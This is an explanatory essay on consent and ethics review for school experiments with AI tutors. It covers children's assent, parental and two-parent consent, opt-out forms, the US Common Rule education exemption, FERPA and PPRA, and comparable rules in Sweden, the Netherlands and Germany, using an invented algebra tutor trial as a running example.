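# Consent and research ethics in school experiments with AI

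## How consent works when research subjects are children

In school experiments with AI, researchers, companies or school systems try out AI tutors, chatbots or classroom recording systems on pupils, usually during ordinary lessons. Most of these pupils are too young to give legal consent to research, so the decision to include them falls largely to the school, the parents and an ethics board. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. The child also has a say, but a weaker one than an adult would have.

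In an invented example, a university team and a software company want to know whether an AI tutor improves pupils' algebra. The tutor is a chatbot that gives hints, checks working and generates answers to questions. They plan to test it at a secondary school with six maths classes in one year group, about 170 pupils aged 12 and 13. The team draws lots to choose three classes that will use the tutor in two lessons a week for ten weeks, while the other three carry on with worksheets. All the pupils will sit the same test at the end. The team will collect the scores and a log of everything the pupils type, and the company would like to keep the logs to improve its product.

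Researchers call this a field experiment because it takes place in a working school. The team uses cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups, here classes, at random to the tutor or to ordinary lessons. *Informed consent in cluster randomised trials* (Nix, Weijer and colleagues, 2021) lists communities, clinics and schools as typical groups. Individual randomisation assigns each pupil separately, which is awkward in a classroom because a teacher can hardly run two versions of one lesson, and pupils with the tutor would show it to those without.

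The consent rules for school experiments grew out of medicine. *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, a response to experiments on concentration camp prisoners, calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires the legal capacity to give it, which, read literally, rules out research on children. The World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* describes the 1964 declaration, which the association revised in 2024, as a protection against unethical medical experiments. In 1979 a US national commission made explicit room for children in the Belmont Report (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). The commission wanted researchers to get a third party's permission for people who cannot decide alone, and to honour those people's own objections in nearly all cases. It declined to set policy for social experiments, which school trials resemble at least as much as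 they resemble drug trials.

### Information, understanding and free choice

The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. For the tutor trial, information means telling families what the pupils will do and why, what might go wrong, how it may help, and that they can ask questions or stop at any time. The British Educational Research Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Educational Research* (2024) add what happens to the data, who will see it and how it may be used later. The Belmont commission's suggested standard was a "reasonable volunteer", someone who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their own care and perhaps not fully understood. Pupils are seldom in that position at school, where almost everything an adult gives them is supposed to be for their own good.

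Age most directly affects how well children understand what they are consenting to. In *Beyond yes or no*, Mills, Watkins and colleagues (2026) look back on five years of developing games about the law with more than 600 children and teenagers, mostly in UK schools. At first they asked children of every age to sign a consent form. Excited children signed without question so that the activity could begin, and one primary pupil filled in the parent's form in red crayon. The team stopped asking children under 13 for signatures and instead went through illustrated cards aloud at the start of each session. Older pupils can read a form and still misunderstand it. Earlier research that Mills and colleagues review found that young people often think an initial yes obliges them to continue.

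A teacher's authority can limit pupils' freedom to refuse. In the first session with one secondary school group, many pupils told the researchers that they were not happy to be there because they were missing PE or art. The researchers explained the right to withdraw, but the teacher then told the pupils that they could not leave the room and had to take part, and they did. The researchers later left all the group's work out of the dataset. This respected the pupils' refusal with regard to their data, but they had still spent the session doing something they had declined to do.

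Pupils can feel pressure to take part even when nobody orders them to, since the person handing out the AI tutor may also mark their work. Stanford University's *School-Based Research* asks researchers to state that taking part will not affect grades or relationships within the school, and to keep classroom teachers from running study procedures unless the ethics board's paperwork names them as co-investigators.

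An adult who leaves a study can go home, but school attendance is compulsory, so a pupil who refuses the tutor still needs something to do under supervision. Mills and colleagues arranged quiet alternatives such as reading. Some teachers still worried that children who learned to refuse research would start refusing lessons.

### Four separate decisions

Before a school trial of an AI tutor starts, the headteacher signs an agreement, parents return forms, pupils say whether they want to take part, and someone establishes a legal basis for handling the data. These steps are separate, but people can easily assume that completing one settles the others.

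The headteacher's signature is a gatekeeper agreement, in which a headteacher, school or district allows a study to take place. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds school trials, has schools sign a memorandum of understanding. EEF's *Recruitment and Retention Guidance* (2026) states that a school is signing up to the trial, not simply to the product, and must stay in even if it is randomly assigned to the control group, which does not receive the product. An ethics board cannot give this agreement on the school's behalf. The University of Oregon's *Minors in Research* notes that a district may turn away a study that the board has approved.

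Parental consent is a parent's or guardian's agreement that a child can take part. US regulations call it "permission" and reserve "consent" for people who decide for themselves. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) says parents should generally receive the information an adult subject would. In the UK, two public research funders, the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), expect parental consent for children under 16. The law requires only one parent's consent when the child is not competent to decide, but the MRC/ESRC's *Involving Children in Research* recommends involving both parents and usually leaving the child out if they disagree. Some rules require both parents to agree, which is called two-parent consent.

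A child's own agreement to take part in research is called assent. The US definition, in eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions* (1983), requires an affirmative agreement and excludes "mere failure to object". A twelve-year-old who logs in to the AI tutor because the teacher told the class to has not assented. In most cases, according to the University of Oregon, either the parent or the child can veto the child's participation. The British funders want researchers always to respect a child's refusal, but American review boards may waive assent when, for example, the children cannot reasonably be consulted, or when the research offers a direct benefit to their health or well-being that they could not get outside it.

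Consent to take part in research is separate from the legal basis for processing personal data, which need not be consent under European and British data protection law. The *AESC student privacy notice* (2026), from the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), gives "legitimate interests" as the basis for using students' personal data in one current study. A research team could therefore lawfully hold a child's records even if nobody at home had agreed to it.

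### When a form does not come back

Suppose the team sends home 170 consent forms, and 104 come back with a yes, 6 come back with a no, and 60 are never returned. Under opt-in (or active) consent, a child is in the study only if a parent says yes, so the team has 104 pupils. Under opt-out (or passive) consent, a child is in the study unless a parent says no, so the team also includes the 60 pupils whose parents didn't reply, for a total of 164.

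BERA prefers opt-in but accepts opt-out in some circumstances. TASO's *Research Ethics Guidance* (2022), from a British higher education charity, lists "opt-out consent" among terms that are common in practice but ethically unhelpful. But opt-in excludes children whose parents struggle with forms or never see them, and those children may be the ones a tutor should help. Mills and colleagues used opt-out in three schools after one of them asked for it so that all eleven of its classes of 7- to 11-year-olds could take part. Parents had a week to object and none did. The researchers think this may be because the schools had endorsed the project so strongly. For another school, the team translated its opt-in form into five languages. Few parents returned it, and some of those who did clearly refused. The families and procedures differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be cautious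 about treating silence as agreement.

US research rules do not count opt-out as parental consent, according to Stanford University and the University of Oregon. Oregon tells researchers who want an opt-out procedure to apply for a waiver, which is an ethics board's decision to drop or alter a consent requirement for one study. The board must find, among other things, that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that the team could not carry it out without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. The tutor team would have to show why sixty missing forms make the trial impossible rather than just inconvenient. The team could instead ask the board to waive only the signature, in which case a parent still has to choose, perhaps by clicking yes or no on a web page.

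Some US studies of normal classroom practice are legally exempt from most of the usual review and consent requirements. A study with a waiver, however, remains under the ethics board's review.

Research poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort that researchers expect is neither more likely nor more severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. An algebra quiz easily meets this standard. A chatbot that talks freely with twelve-year-olds needs more thought. OHRP lets a board take precautions into account, so the chatbot might qualify as a tutor in a supervised lesson but not as an unsupervised companion at home. Boards may also disagree about the baseline. If many of the pupils already talk to chatbots in the evening, one board may decide that the trial adds little risk to their daily lives, while another may compare the tutor with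 the worksheets it replaces and decide that it adds a good deal.

### Receiving the tutor and being studied

When a parent of a child in one of the AI tutor classes refuses consent, it is not obvious what the parent has refused. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, written for health research, treats informed consent as generally covering random allocation, the intervention and data collection, and allows that different participants may need to consent to different elements. The research team may have randomly assigned classes before sending consent letters home, in which case the parent can refuse only the tutor and the data collection.

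If a child refuses to share data, the researchers can simply leave out that child's scores and logs. Whether a child can refuse the AI tutor itself depends on how the class uses it. If pupils work on separate laptops, the teacher can give that child a worksheet instead. If the teacher puts the tutor on the classroom screen and plans each lesson around its reports, nobody in the room can avoid it. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* notes that people who refuse an intervention often cannot avoid it when it reaches their whole group, and concludes that this undermines the purpose of consent.

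Many research teams ask for consent only to data collection, which *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* describes as common in cluster trials. The EEF typically gives parents two weeks to withdraw a child from the evaluation rather than from the programme. For projects the Youth Endowment Fund launched in 2019 and 2020, its *Guidance for projects and evaluators* let children leave the evaluation but stay in the programme. One researcher surveyed for *Participant Informed Consent in Cluster Randomized Trials* reported that an ethics committee had classed the intervention as development work and reviewed only the data collection.

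The case for this practice is that schools choose textbooks and software all the time without asking parents. The Belmont Report supports this argument up to a point, since it says a procedure does not become research merely by being new. But it also says that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed. It matters who brought the tutor into the classroom. If the school had already bought it for everyone and the researchers only analyse the results, there is little to ask about besides the data. In the invented trial, the researchers drew lots to give the tutor to three classes and withhold it from three others, so a pupil whose data they discard has still spent ten weeks in their experiment.

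### What AI adds

BERA acknowledges that ethical conventions are less settled for research with AI than for most educational research, but says the fundamental principles still apply. They are harder to apply to the tutor than to a workbook, for four reasons.

An AI tutor composes each answer when a pupil asks for it, so parents and ethics boards cannot read its answers in advance as they could read a workbook. Researchers can describe the tutor's purpose, its filters and how it behaved in testing. Consent therefore covers a range of likely output, and the board's judgement that the study poses minimal risk depends partly on an estimate of how often the tutor will produce something wrong or upsetting.

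The logs also contain more personal information than test scores. Eighty-five pupils over twenty lessons will produce about 1,700 conversations, and some will mention illness, family or a named friend who never agreed to take part. Removing every identity could leave the school unable to respond to a concern about a child's safety. Mills and colleagues knew their participants by pseudonyms, but when one child's work contained a story that might have alluded to sexual violence, the school's safeguarding lead could still work out who had written it and follow it up. The tutor team needs to decide beforehand who reads the logs and how quickly, and to warn families that confidentiality has limits.

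If the company replaces the tutor's underlying model in week five, children will be using a different tutor from the one their parents agreed to. BERA suggests renegotiating consent with participants or gatekeepers when unforeseen consequences arise, and MRC/ESRC recommend checking regularly that families are willing to continue. Neither recommendation specifies how large a software update has to be before parents need a new letter. The team could keep the same version for all ten weeks, or list in the first letter the changes that would lead it to ask parents again.

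The company also wants to train a model on the logs of the children's conversations. This is a further use of their data, and BERA expects researchers to disclose possible reuse when they first ask for consent. Training also limits withdrawal, because the team can delete a pupil's log on request but can't remove what a model has already learned from it. The consent form therefore needs a separate question about training, so that parents can refuse it and still agree to the trial. It also needs to state the date after which withdrawal can no longer undo the training.

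## United States rules: when a classroom study needs parental consent

American researchers can often test a teaching method on schoolchildren without asking the parents. Jill Barshay, who covers education research for The Hechinger Report, was surprised to learn that even researchers from outside the school can do this. An exemption in the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, allows it. Federal agencies heavily revised the 1991 policy in 2017. The revised version has applied to new studies since January 2019 and was still in force in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

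An ethics board first decides whether a project is research and whether the Common Rule covers it. If both are true, the board decides whether the study qualifies for the exemption, which a study of an AI tutor may or may not. If the study is not exempt, the board judges how risky it is, whose consent the researchers need, and whether to waive any of the consent requirements.

### Research and federal funding

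The current text in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A school that tries an AI tutor in two classes to decide whether to renew its subscription mainly wants information for its own use. Stanford University notes that such projects, often started by the school's own administration, may count as quality improvement instead of research. A university team that designs the same comparison to publish the results for other schools is doing research, even though the pupils may notice no difference.

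The rule covers research only if it has human subjects. Pupils are subjects if researchers obtain information about them through an intervention, which includes changing their environment for research purposes. Pupils are therefore subjects when a team draws lots to decide which classes get a tutor, even if the team never meets them.

If the company only wants the chat logs to improve its product, it is harder to say whether it is doing research, since it may not be seeking generalisable knowledge. The Congressional Research Service lists the use of identifiable private information to develop AI applications as an open issue. It suggests that policymakers may want to consider whether the Common Rule should apply to such work and whether the rule's protections are sufficient.

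The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so whether it applies to a school trial can depend on who funds it. The agencies in the Federal Register (2017) notice of the revision include the Department of Education and the National Science Foundation, both plausible funders of such a trial. Subpart D, a separate part of the regulations, adds protections for children. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies it to research that HHS conducts or supports, and the Department of Education has its own version.

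A company that pays for its own test of its AI tutor and has no university partner may not be covered by these rules. University review boards generally follow the federal rules regardless of who funds the study, as The Hechinger Report explains, and independent researchers need an outside board's review to publish in a peer-reviewed journal. Some large school systems, including New York City's, also have their own boards, which must vet any study of their students.

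### The exemption for normal educational practices

The most important exemption for classroom trials is 45 CFR 46.104(d)(1), which covers research in "established or commonly accepted educational settings" that "specifically involves normal educational practices". Its examples include "the comparison among instructional techniques, curricula, or classroom management methods". Under the Common Rule, an exempt study needs neither parental consent nor the child's assent, although a university, a school district or state law may still require them.

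Kimberly Kendziora, who chairs the ethics board at the nonprofit American Institutes for Research, told The Hechinger Report that the rules have contained this exception since their first edition. Policymakers wanted teachers to try new methods and check whether they worked. If every test of a new way to teach reading required signed permission slips from thirty families, Barshay writes, most teachers wouldn't bother.

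The 2017 revision added a condition (University of Northern Colorado, *Exempt Comparison Chart*). The practices must now be unlikely to harm pupils' chance to learn what the curriculum requires, or the way teachers are assessed. In 2018 an advisory committee to HHS suggested that boards might check whether the study takes pupils away from a curriculum aligned with state tests, or uses up teaching time. They might also check whether taking part, refusing or getting poor results could affect a teacher's performance review.

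The education exemption applies equally to children and adults, but several others are narrower for children or exclude them. The exemption that can cover surveys and interviews with adults covers children only in educational tests and in observations of public behaviour where the researchers do not take part. The exemption for brief, harmless behavioural experiments covers only adults. HHS updated Subpart D in October 2024 to specify which of the revised exemptions apply to children.

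A study may combine exempt categories, but everything it does with its subjects has to fit into at least one of them, so a single interview with a pupil could make the whole study lose its exemption. A team could compare two teaching methods under the education exemption and add a maths test under the exemption for educational tests, if it records the scores anonymously or if disclosing them could not harm the pupils. Kendziora is stricter and says an extra test requires parental consent.

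The education exemption has no explicit privacy safeguards and does not require researchers to notify families or make participation voluntary. The HHS committee thought that the exemption's drafters may have been relying on student-records law to protect the data. It advised boards not to approve a data collection method under the exemption just because it is used in a school, noting that the Stanford Prison Experiment also took place in an educational setting.

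### Consent when the study is not exempt

OHRP's *Special Protections for Children as Research Subjects* divides research with children into four risk categories. Most classroom studies that are not exempt probably fall into the lowest, which covers studies that pose no more than minimal risk. The next covers studies that pose more than minimal risk but may directly benefit the children taking part. In both categories, the institutional review board may decide that one parent's consent is enough. In the other two, both parents must normally agree.

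If a board decides that an AI tutor poses more than minimal risk because it has open-ended conversations with pupils that nobody monitors, the researchers would have to show that the likely benefit to those pupils justifies the risk. They would also have to show that the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as with the available alternatives. For algebra, these include a teacher and a worksheet, which both carry little risk. It would probably be easier to add supervision and filters until the study qualifies as minimal risk.

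The board must also make sure researchers ask for assent from children who are capable of giving it. It judges whether they are capable from their age, maturity and psychological state, either for the whole group or child by child. Pupils of 12 and 13 can say whether they want to use a tutor, but the board may waive their assent on the same grounds as their parents' consent.

Before the board waives consent under the general provision, it must document five findings. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, it could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. If the researchers use identifiable information, the board must also find that the study could not practicably be done with anonymous information. Finally, the researchers must give families further information afterwards whenever that is appropriate.

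For a school trial, impracticability is likely to be the hardest condition for a waiver to show. Signatures are especially difficult to collect in low-income and immigrant communities, according to The Hechinger Report, and a team could argue that a study without children from those communities would not answer its question. That argument's strength depends on how much opt-in consent distorts the sample. Stanford University also considers the pupils' age, and may accept a waiver for high school students that it would refuse for younger children. Its board looks at whether the research resembles ordinary school activities and, if so, what permission a school would normally want for them.

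Researchers may ask families for "broad consent" to store identifiable information, such as chat logs that identify a student, and use it in later studies that they cannot yet describe in detail. If a parent refuses, the review board cannot then waive consent for that storage and reuse.

### Student records and surveys

Two further federal laws apply to schools that receive money from Department of Education programmes, including public elementary and secondary schools. They apply even when a study is exempt from the Common Rule. (COPPA, the children's online privacy law, separately restricts the company running the tutor.)

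The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) governs the release of student records. A school generally needs a parent's written permission before it gives identifiable records to outsiders, with some exceptions for research. One exception allows a school to share records for a study done on its behalf to improve instruction, under a written agreement that restricts their use. Schools can also replace names with code numbers, and researchers often obtain grades and test scores this way without asking parents. Transferring records triggers FERPA, but changing how a school teaches maths does not.

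The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) requires prior consent when pupils have to take a survey on a protected topic as part of a programme that the Department of Education funds. For most minors, this means written consent from a parent or guardian (Duke Health IRB, 2022). Protected topics include mental health, political affiliations, religious practices, family income, illegal or demeaning behaviour, and criticism of close relatives. For other surveys on these topics, schools must notify parents and let them opt their children out. Parents also have a right to see the questions.

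A questionnaire about whether the tutor's hints were clear would not cover any of the protected topics. PPRA is harder to apply to chat logs. A pupil may tell a tutor about a parent's drinking without being asked, and a law written around survey questions gives a board little guidance on such disclosures.

### One study, three versions

Suppose a school district already uses two AI maths tutors. A university team with federal funding randomly assigns one of them to each of twelve classes for a term, then compares the pupils' ordinary course grades. Both tutors follow the district's syllabus, and pupils use them only in maths lessons.

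This version probably qualifies for the education exemption because it compares two instructional techniques that the district's teachers already use and takes no time from other subjects. The grades would exist without the study, and Kendziora told The Hechinger Report that researchers can avoid parental consent when they rely on measures like these. If the district removes the names before handing over the grades, the team does not need permission under FERPA either, so the parents might never learn that the study took place.

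Now the team adds a ten-minute survey about confidence in maths and asks for the chat logs. The exemption for surveys does not cover children. A lenient board might treat a few questions about the lessons as part of normal teaching, because the education exemption does not address data collection. But Kendziora says a special survey requires parental consent. The team's board would probably classify the study as minimal risk, require one parent's consent and have the team ask the pupils for assent. If the survey includes questions about anxiety or low mood, PPRA may apply too.

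The logs would be a problem even without the survey. If the tutors store every conversation anyway, the team could try a separate exemption for research on existing information. It requires the researchers to record the information so that nobody can readily identify a pupil, and not to contact or try to re-identify pupils. But deleting the username from each file does not remove the names and other personal details that pupils type. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators also worry that AI is making it easier to re-identify data that the Common Rule treats as anonymous.

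The logs may also contain admissions that could hurt a pupil at school. The HHS committee advised against using the education exemption for data whose disclosure could damage a pupil's reputation or educational advancement, such as a survey in which students admit to cheating. A log in which a pupil asks the tutor to write out a whole homework assignment is similar. The team could ask the board to waive consent for the logs alone, but it would struggle to show that asking parents about the logs is impracticable when it is already writing to all of them about the survey.

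In the third version the team drops the survey and the logs and films the lessons. Kendziora says that video, audio and photographs require parental consent. The regulation is less direct, since its education exemption does not mention recording. The exemption for observing public behaviour does mention it, but it covers research with children only if the researchers stay out of the activity, and a classroom is not obviously a public place. Under the Common Rule, behaviour counts as private information if the person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording it. Faces and voices are also harder to replace with code numbers than names in a list of grades. The tutors and lessons are the same as in the first version, but the team now needs parental consent because of the camera.

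### An exempt study that asked anyway

Two connected studies at the University of Washington show how differently a review board can treat similar activities. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) examined how children think AI reasons. The children solved visual puzzles from a test for AI systems themselves, without an AI tutor. In each puzzle, they worked out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applied it to a new grid. They then explained whether and how they thought AI could do the same.

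The first study was a 90-minute design session with eight children, which the researchers filmed with webcams. The university's ethics board approved the work, and the researchers obtained parental consent and the children's assent. In the second study, 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) took part at a booth called "Puzzleland" at a campus outreach event. The board ruled this study exempt because the activities were "educational in nature", so the researchers did not need consent. They still asked each child for written assent and each accompanying adult for verbal consent, and told the children they could stop at any time.

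Children in grades 3 to 5 often thought that AI could reason simply because it was AI, while older children more often described it as learning patterns from data. By grade 7, no children in the sample expressed the first idea.

The exemption is easy to defend for the puzzles. The HHS committee found that boards accept Scout meetings and soccer practice as educational settings, so a university science event could reasonably count as one too. The short background survey and the worksheet about AI are less obviously normal educational practices, and another board might have treated them as survey research with children, which is not exempt. The adults' verbal consent was also weaker than parental consent, because some of the adults may have been teachers. But the researchers gave every child a real chance to refuse, which the exemption did not require. This was fairly easy at a booth that children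 chose to visit, and would be harder in a compulsory maths lesson.

### Whether an AI tutor is a "normal" practice

The regulation does not define "normal educational practices". The HHS committee proposed defining them as activities "routinely used in similar educational settings and/or" considered proven with the population under study. The "and/or" greatly affects which AI tutors qualify. If routine use is enough, a tutor qualifies once comparable schools commonly use it, whether or not it works. If the practice must also be proven, a popular tutor without good trials does not qualify. The committee asked OHRP for guidance on the limits of the term.

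Researchers who favour the exemption can point out that schools have used maths software for decades and that the regulation expressly covers comparisons of instructional techniques. They can also argue that requiring parents' consent only when someone measures the results gives schools a reason not to measure them. This is a good argument for a tutor that pupils already use, like the two in the example, but it is weaker if the children would not have used the tutor without the study.

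The argument against the exemption is that an AI tutor shares little with older software except the subject it teaches. Unlike a program whose publisher wrote every question and hint in advance, an AI tutor gives unscripted replies, changes when it is updated and keeps personal details in its logs. A board that exempts an AI tutor because "maths software" is normal has assumed that these differences don't matter.

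Much therefore depends on how the researchers describe the practice. They could describe the same lesson as "pupils get hints while they solve equations", which sounds routine, or as "pupils hold open-ended conversations with a language model", which sounds much less so. A board should at least find out what the tutor does when a pupil changes the subject.

The condition on adverse impact is also hard to apply, because researchers usually run a trial to find out whether the tutor helps. A tutor that gives answers too readily could leave pupils knowing less. The HHS committee's suggested checks, on the curriculum and on teaching time, would not catch this, because a tutor can cover the right syllabus in the scheduled lesson and still teach it badly. A board that takes the condition's wording seriously would want some evidence from earlier use or a small pilot.

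Two review boards can both read the rule correctly and still disagree about whether a study needs parental consent. They may know different schools, set different standards of proof, or have a stricter local policy to apply. New York City's board has a reputation for requiring parental consent where others do not, and The Hechinger Report notes that an identical experiment might need it in one school but not in another. When several American institutions collaborate on a study that the Common Rule covers, they must generally rely on a single board. This avoids conflicting reviews within that study, but another team studying the same AI tutor can still get a different decision.

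A team whose study is exempt can still write to parents. Barshay thinks asking first can protect schools from angry families and lawsuits, but she also says parents who know researchers are studying homework may start helping with it, and pupils who know someone is watching may work harder than usual. A letter that explains the tutor and the data without stating the expected result would avoid some of these effects.

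### Possible changes to the rule

HHS is considering another revision. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* gives "expanding exemptions for certain low-risk research activities" as one example of what might change. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage. A broader exemption could let more AI tutor trials go ahead without parental consent, depending on what HHS counts as low risk and whether the exemption covers research with children.

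In a critical commentary, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) reports that HHS also wants to change the definition of "undue influence". The current rule names children among the groups vulnerable to it and requires boards to make sure studies include additional safeguards for them. Because teachers have authority over their pupils, a narrower definition could matter a good deal in schools.

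HHS had not published a proposed text of the planned rule when Gill wrote on 20 September 2026. The rule was also missing from the *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026), a government list of regulations awaiting White House review. The list ran to 21 October.

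## Rules that require both parents to agree

Researchers use "dual consent" to mean either that both parents agree to the child's taking part or that one parent and the child both agree. Signatures from a mother and her twelve-year-old would fit the second meaning, but they would not meet a rule that requires both parents to agree.

### The American rule and its narrow reach

In the United States, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), both parents must agree if a study poses more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit. One parent is enough if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or "not reasonably available", or if only one has legal responsibility for the child's care and custody.

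An AI tutor that a board considers risky and of doubtful use does not automatically fall into this category. Under OHRP's conditions, the risk can be only a minor increase over minimal risk, and what the children go through must resemble their actual or expected medical, social or educational experiences. The study must also be likely to produce vitally important knowledge about the children's own disorder or condition. *Research Involving Children*, from the National Institutes of Health, therefore excludes healthy children from this category. Difficulty with algebra at age twelve is not a disorder, but a study of how children with dyslexia cope with a chatbot's mistakes might qualify if the board accepted that the knowledge was vital.

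If a study exposes ordinary pupils to more than minimal risk without benefiting them, a board can't approve it on its own, even if both parents agree. If the study addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, the board can refer it to HHS, which consults experts and invites public comment. Developers of a maths tutor could instead argue that it may benefit the pupils, but according to NIH, the benefit must come from the same procedure that carries the risk. Better algebra scores therefore could not justify an upsetting interview added only for research.

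A review board can require more than the regulation does. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Complying with Federal Requirements to Obtain Permission from Both Parents* (2025) lets the institution's review board require permission from both parents as an extra protection in any study with children. An American team may therefore need two signatures for a trial of an AI tutor because of its institution's policy.

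### Sweden: custody and the age of 15

Under Swedish law, the number of guardians who must consent depends on custody, not risk. The ethical review act requires the consent of a younger child's guardians, and the parental code gives both parents a right to decide. One parent's consent is therefore usually not enough, as Uppsala University's *Research involving children* explains. *Vägledning om etikprövning av forskning på människor* (Görman, 2023), a guide for the Swedish Ethical Review Authority, applies this to children under 15 whose guardians share custody.

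Pupils aged 15 to 17 who understand what the research means for them decide alone. Görman finds no legal support for informing their guardians, let alone asking for their consent. The researcher has to judge whether each pupil understands. In a class where only some pupils have turned 15, a team might need two guardians' signatures for each younger pupil and none for the older ones.

These consent provisions apply to research whose method aims to affect participants physically or psychologically, or carries an obvious risk of harming them. An algebra tutor is meant to change what pupils know and how they work, which is arguably a psychological effect, though any lesson arguably has the same effect. A team that randomly assigns children to a chatbot would be wise to assume that the provisions apply. The act does not explicitly require consent for research that only analyses sensitive personal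 data. Informed consent remains a basic ethical principle, but Görman describes some flexibility in how researchers obtain it. For existing data, such as a school's old chat logs, the authority often accepts opt-out consent if the intrusion on privacy is limited.

Sweden is relaxing its ethical review requirements, but not for studies that rely on schoolchildren's consent. An amendment in Svensk författningssamling (2026), the official series of Swedish statutes, exempts some research on sensitive data from review if the participants are at least 18 and supply the data with their own consent. The parliamentary committee report, Riksdagen's *En mer ändamålsenlig reglering av etikprövning av forskning som avser människor*, gives 1 July 2027 as the proposed starting date.

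### Medical and educational research in the Netherlands and Germany

Dutch rules for medical research are stricter than those a tutor trial is likely to face. CCMO, the national committee for medical research on people, requires both parents' consent for children under 12. From 12 to 15, the child and both parents must consent, which combines both meanings of "dual consent". From 16, young people consent for themselves. If a child turns 12 during a study, researchers must then ask for the child's consent, even though the parents have already agreed.

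A team testing a chatbot as a treatment for anxious pupils might need both parents' consent. Testing it as an algebra tutor would normally count as educational research, for which Erasmus University Rotterdam accepts one parent's consent by default, though its ethics committee can ask for both in a particular study. The university's committee for psychology, education and child studies recommends always seeking both parents' consent, so the consent a team seeks can depend as much on its department as on its subject. Pupils older than 11 must also agree.

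In Germany, parents who share custody must in principle decide together, but one can authorise the other to act for both. Kneis (2020), in *Stellungnahme zur Einwilligungsfähigkeit von Jugendlichen eines bestimmten Alters*, a legal opinion for the University of Potsdam's ethics board, borrows a three-step test that the Federal Court of Justice developed for medical treatment:

- If the risks are low, researchers can assume that the parent who signs is acting for both.
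- If the risks are more than trivial, both parents should sign unless the study may benefit the child. If it may, researchers can ask the signing parent whether the other agrees, and can normally trust the answer.
- If the risks are serious, both parents must always sign.

The opinion recommends printing two signature lines on every form, even when one signature is enough. A supervised tutor would probably fall under the first step. An unsupervised chatbot that encouraged pupils to confide in it might fall under the second step. A board would then have to decide whether help with algebra counts as a benefit, which Kneis discusses in terms of treatment.

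More recent guidance written for educational research is less demanding. Meyermann, Thaut and colleagues (2026), in *Einwilligungen rechtssicher gestalten*, find that one parent's signature is usually enough in practice unless there is reason for doubt. Of the sixteen federal states, only Hamburg seems to say this explicitly for school studies. Researchers who want to be safe can obtain both signatures, or add a sentence to the form in which the signing parent declares consent on behalf of both. That sentence is easy to add and may well be true, but the researchers have no way of knowing. German states also commonly ask for the pupil's own consent alongside a parent's from the age of 14, or from grade 7, which could include the pupils in the tutor trial.

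### The wider European spread

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights compared the member states' rules in *Child participation in research* (2014). Its information dates from January 2014, before the current European data protection law, so it shows how much national traditions differ but not what a research team must do now. In French schools, researchers had to inform families but did not need consent from parents or children. In Belgian schools, the head or a teacher could consent in the parents' place. Croatia required written consent from the parents of every child in a school study, as well as approval from the ministry and the head. Greece required parents, children and the ministry to agree, and the ministry's decision could take from two weeks to nine months.

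For most countries, FRA recorded the age up to which researchers needed "parental consent" but not whether one parent alone could give it. For clinical trials, *Ethical and procedural issues for applying researcher-driven multi-national paediatric clinical trials* reports that both parents had to consent in Italy, Greece, Cyprus, Albania and Tunisia, while one was enough in the UK and Egypt. These requirements don't necessarily apply to research in schools, as the Dutch rules show.

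| Country | Medical research | The algebra tutor trial, with pupils aged 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Both parents if the risk is above minimal and the child gets no direct benefit | Usually one parent; none if the study is exempt |
| Sweden | Both guardians if they share custody and the child is under 15, with extra rules for clinical trials | Both guardians if they share custody, provided the tutor counts as a method meant to affect pupils |
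| Netherlands | Both parents under 12; the child and the parents from 12 to 16 | One parent by default at Erasmus University Rotterdam, plus the child |
| Germany | Legal representatives in drug and device trials, plus the child if capable | Usually one parent, sometimes plus the pupil |
| United Kingdom | One parent | One parent, though public funders recommend involving both |

### When a parent is missing or says no

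Under a two-parent rule, a child cannot take part if either parent refuses. A parent who refuses has made a decision, and SACHRP's *Parental Permission in Research involving Children* (2018), a recommendation from an advisory committee to HHS, warns researchers not to treat that parent as "not reasonably available".

When both parents must agree, SACHRP would excuse researchers from asking a parent whose whereabouts are unknown, who can't be reached in prison or on military duty, or who has chosen not to be involved in the child's care. Researchers would still have to ask a parent who is at work, travelling or living in another country. Parents who live apart can agree separately, on different days and by different means. If a parent agrees by phone but has no way of sending a signature, SACHRP would let the study go ahead without one.

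Johns Hopkins Medicine has a procedure for seeking both parents' permission. The researcher asks the parent who is present whether the other is alive and shares custody, then phones the absent parent and sends the forms. If the absent parent does not respond to repeated calls, for example after at least two messages over 48 hours, the researcher may record that parent as unavailable. If the researcher has only a postal address, they write and wait at least ten days for a reply. If the absent parent responds later and refuses, the child's participation ends.

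If the researcher reaches the absent parent, who then forgets to return the form, the child cannot take part, even though the child could have taken part if the parent had never been reached. The rule makes some sense because a parent who was reached has had a chance to decide, and nobody can tell whether they forgot or had doubts. But it also gives researchers an incentive not to try too hard to reach absent parents.

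The procedure also assumes that the researcher meets a parent, as happens in a hospital. In a school study, the form usually goes home in the child's bag. The school office may know who has custody, but telling the researchers would reveal private information about families who haven't agreed to anything yet.

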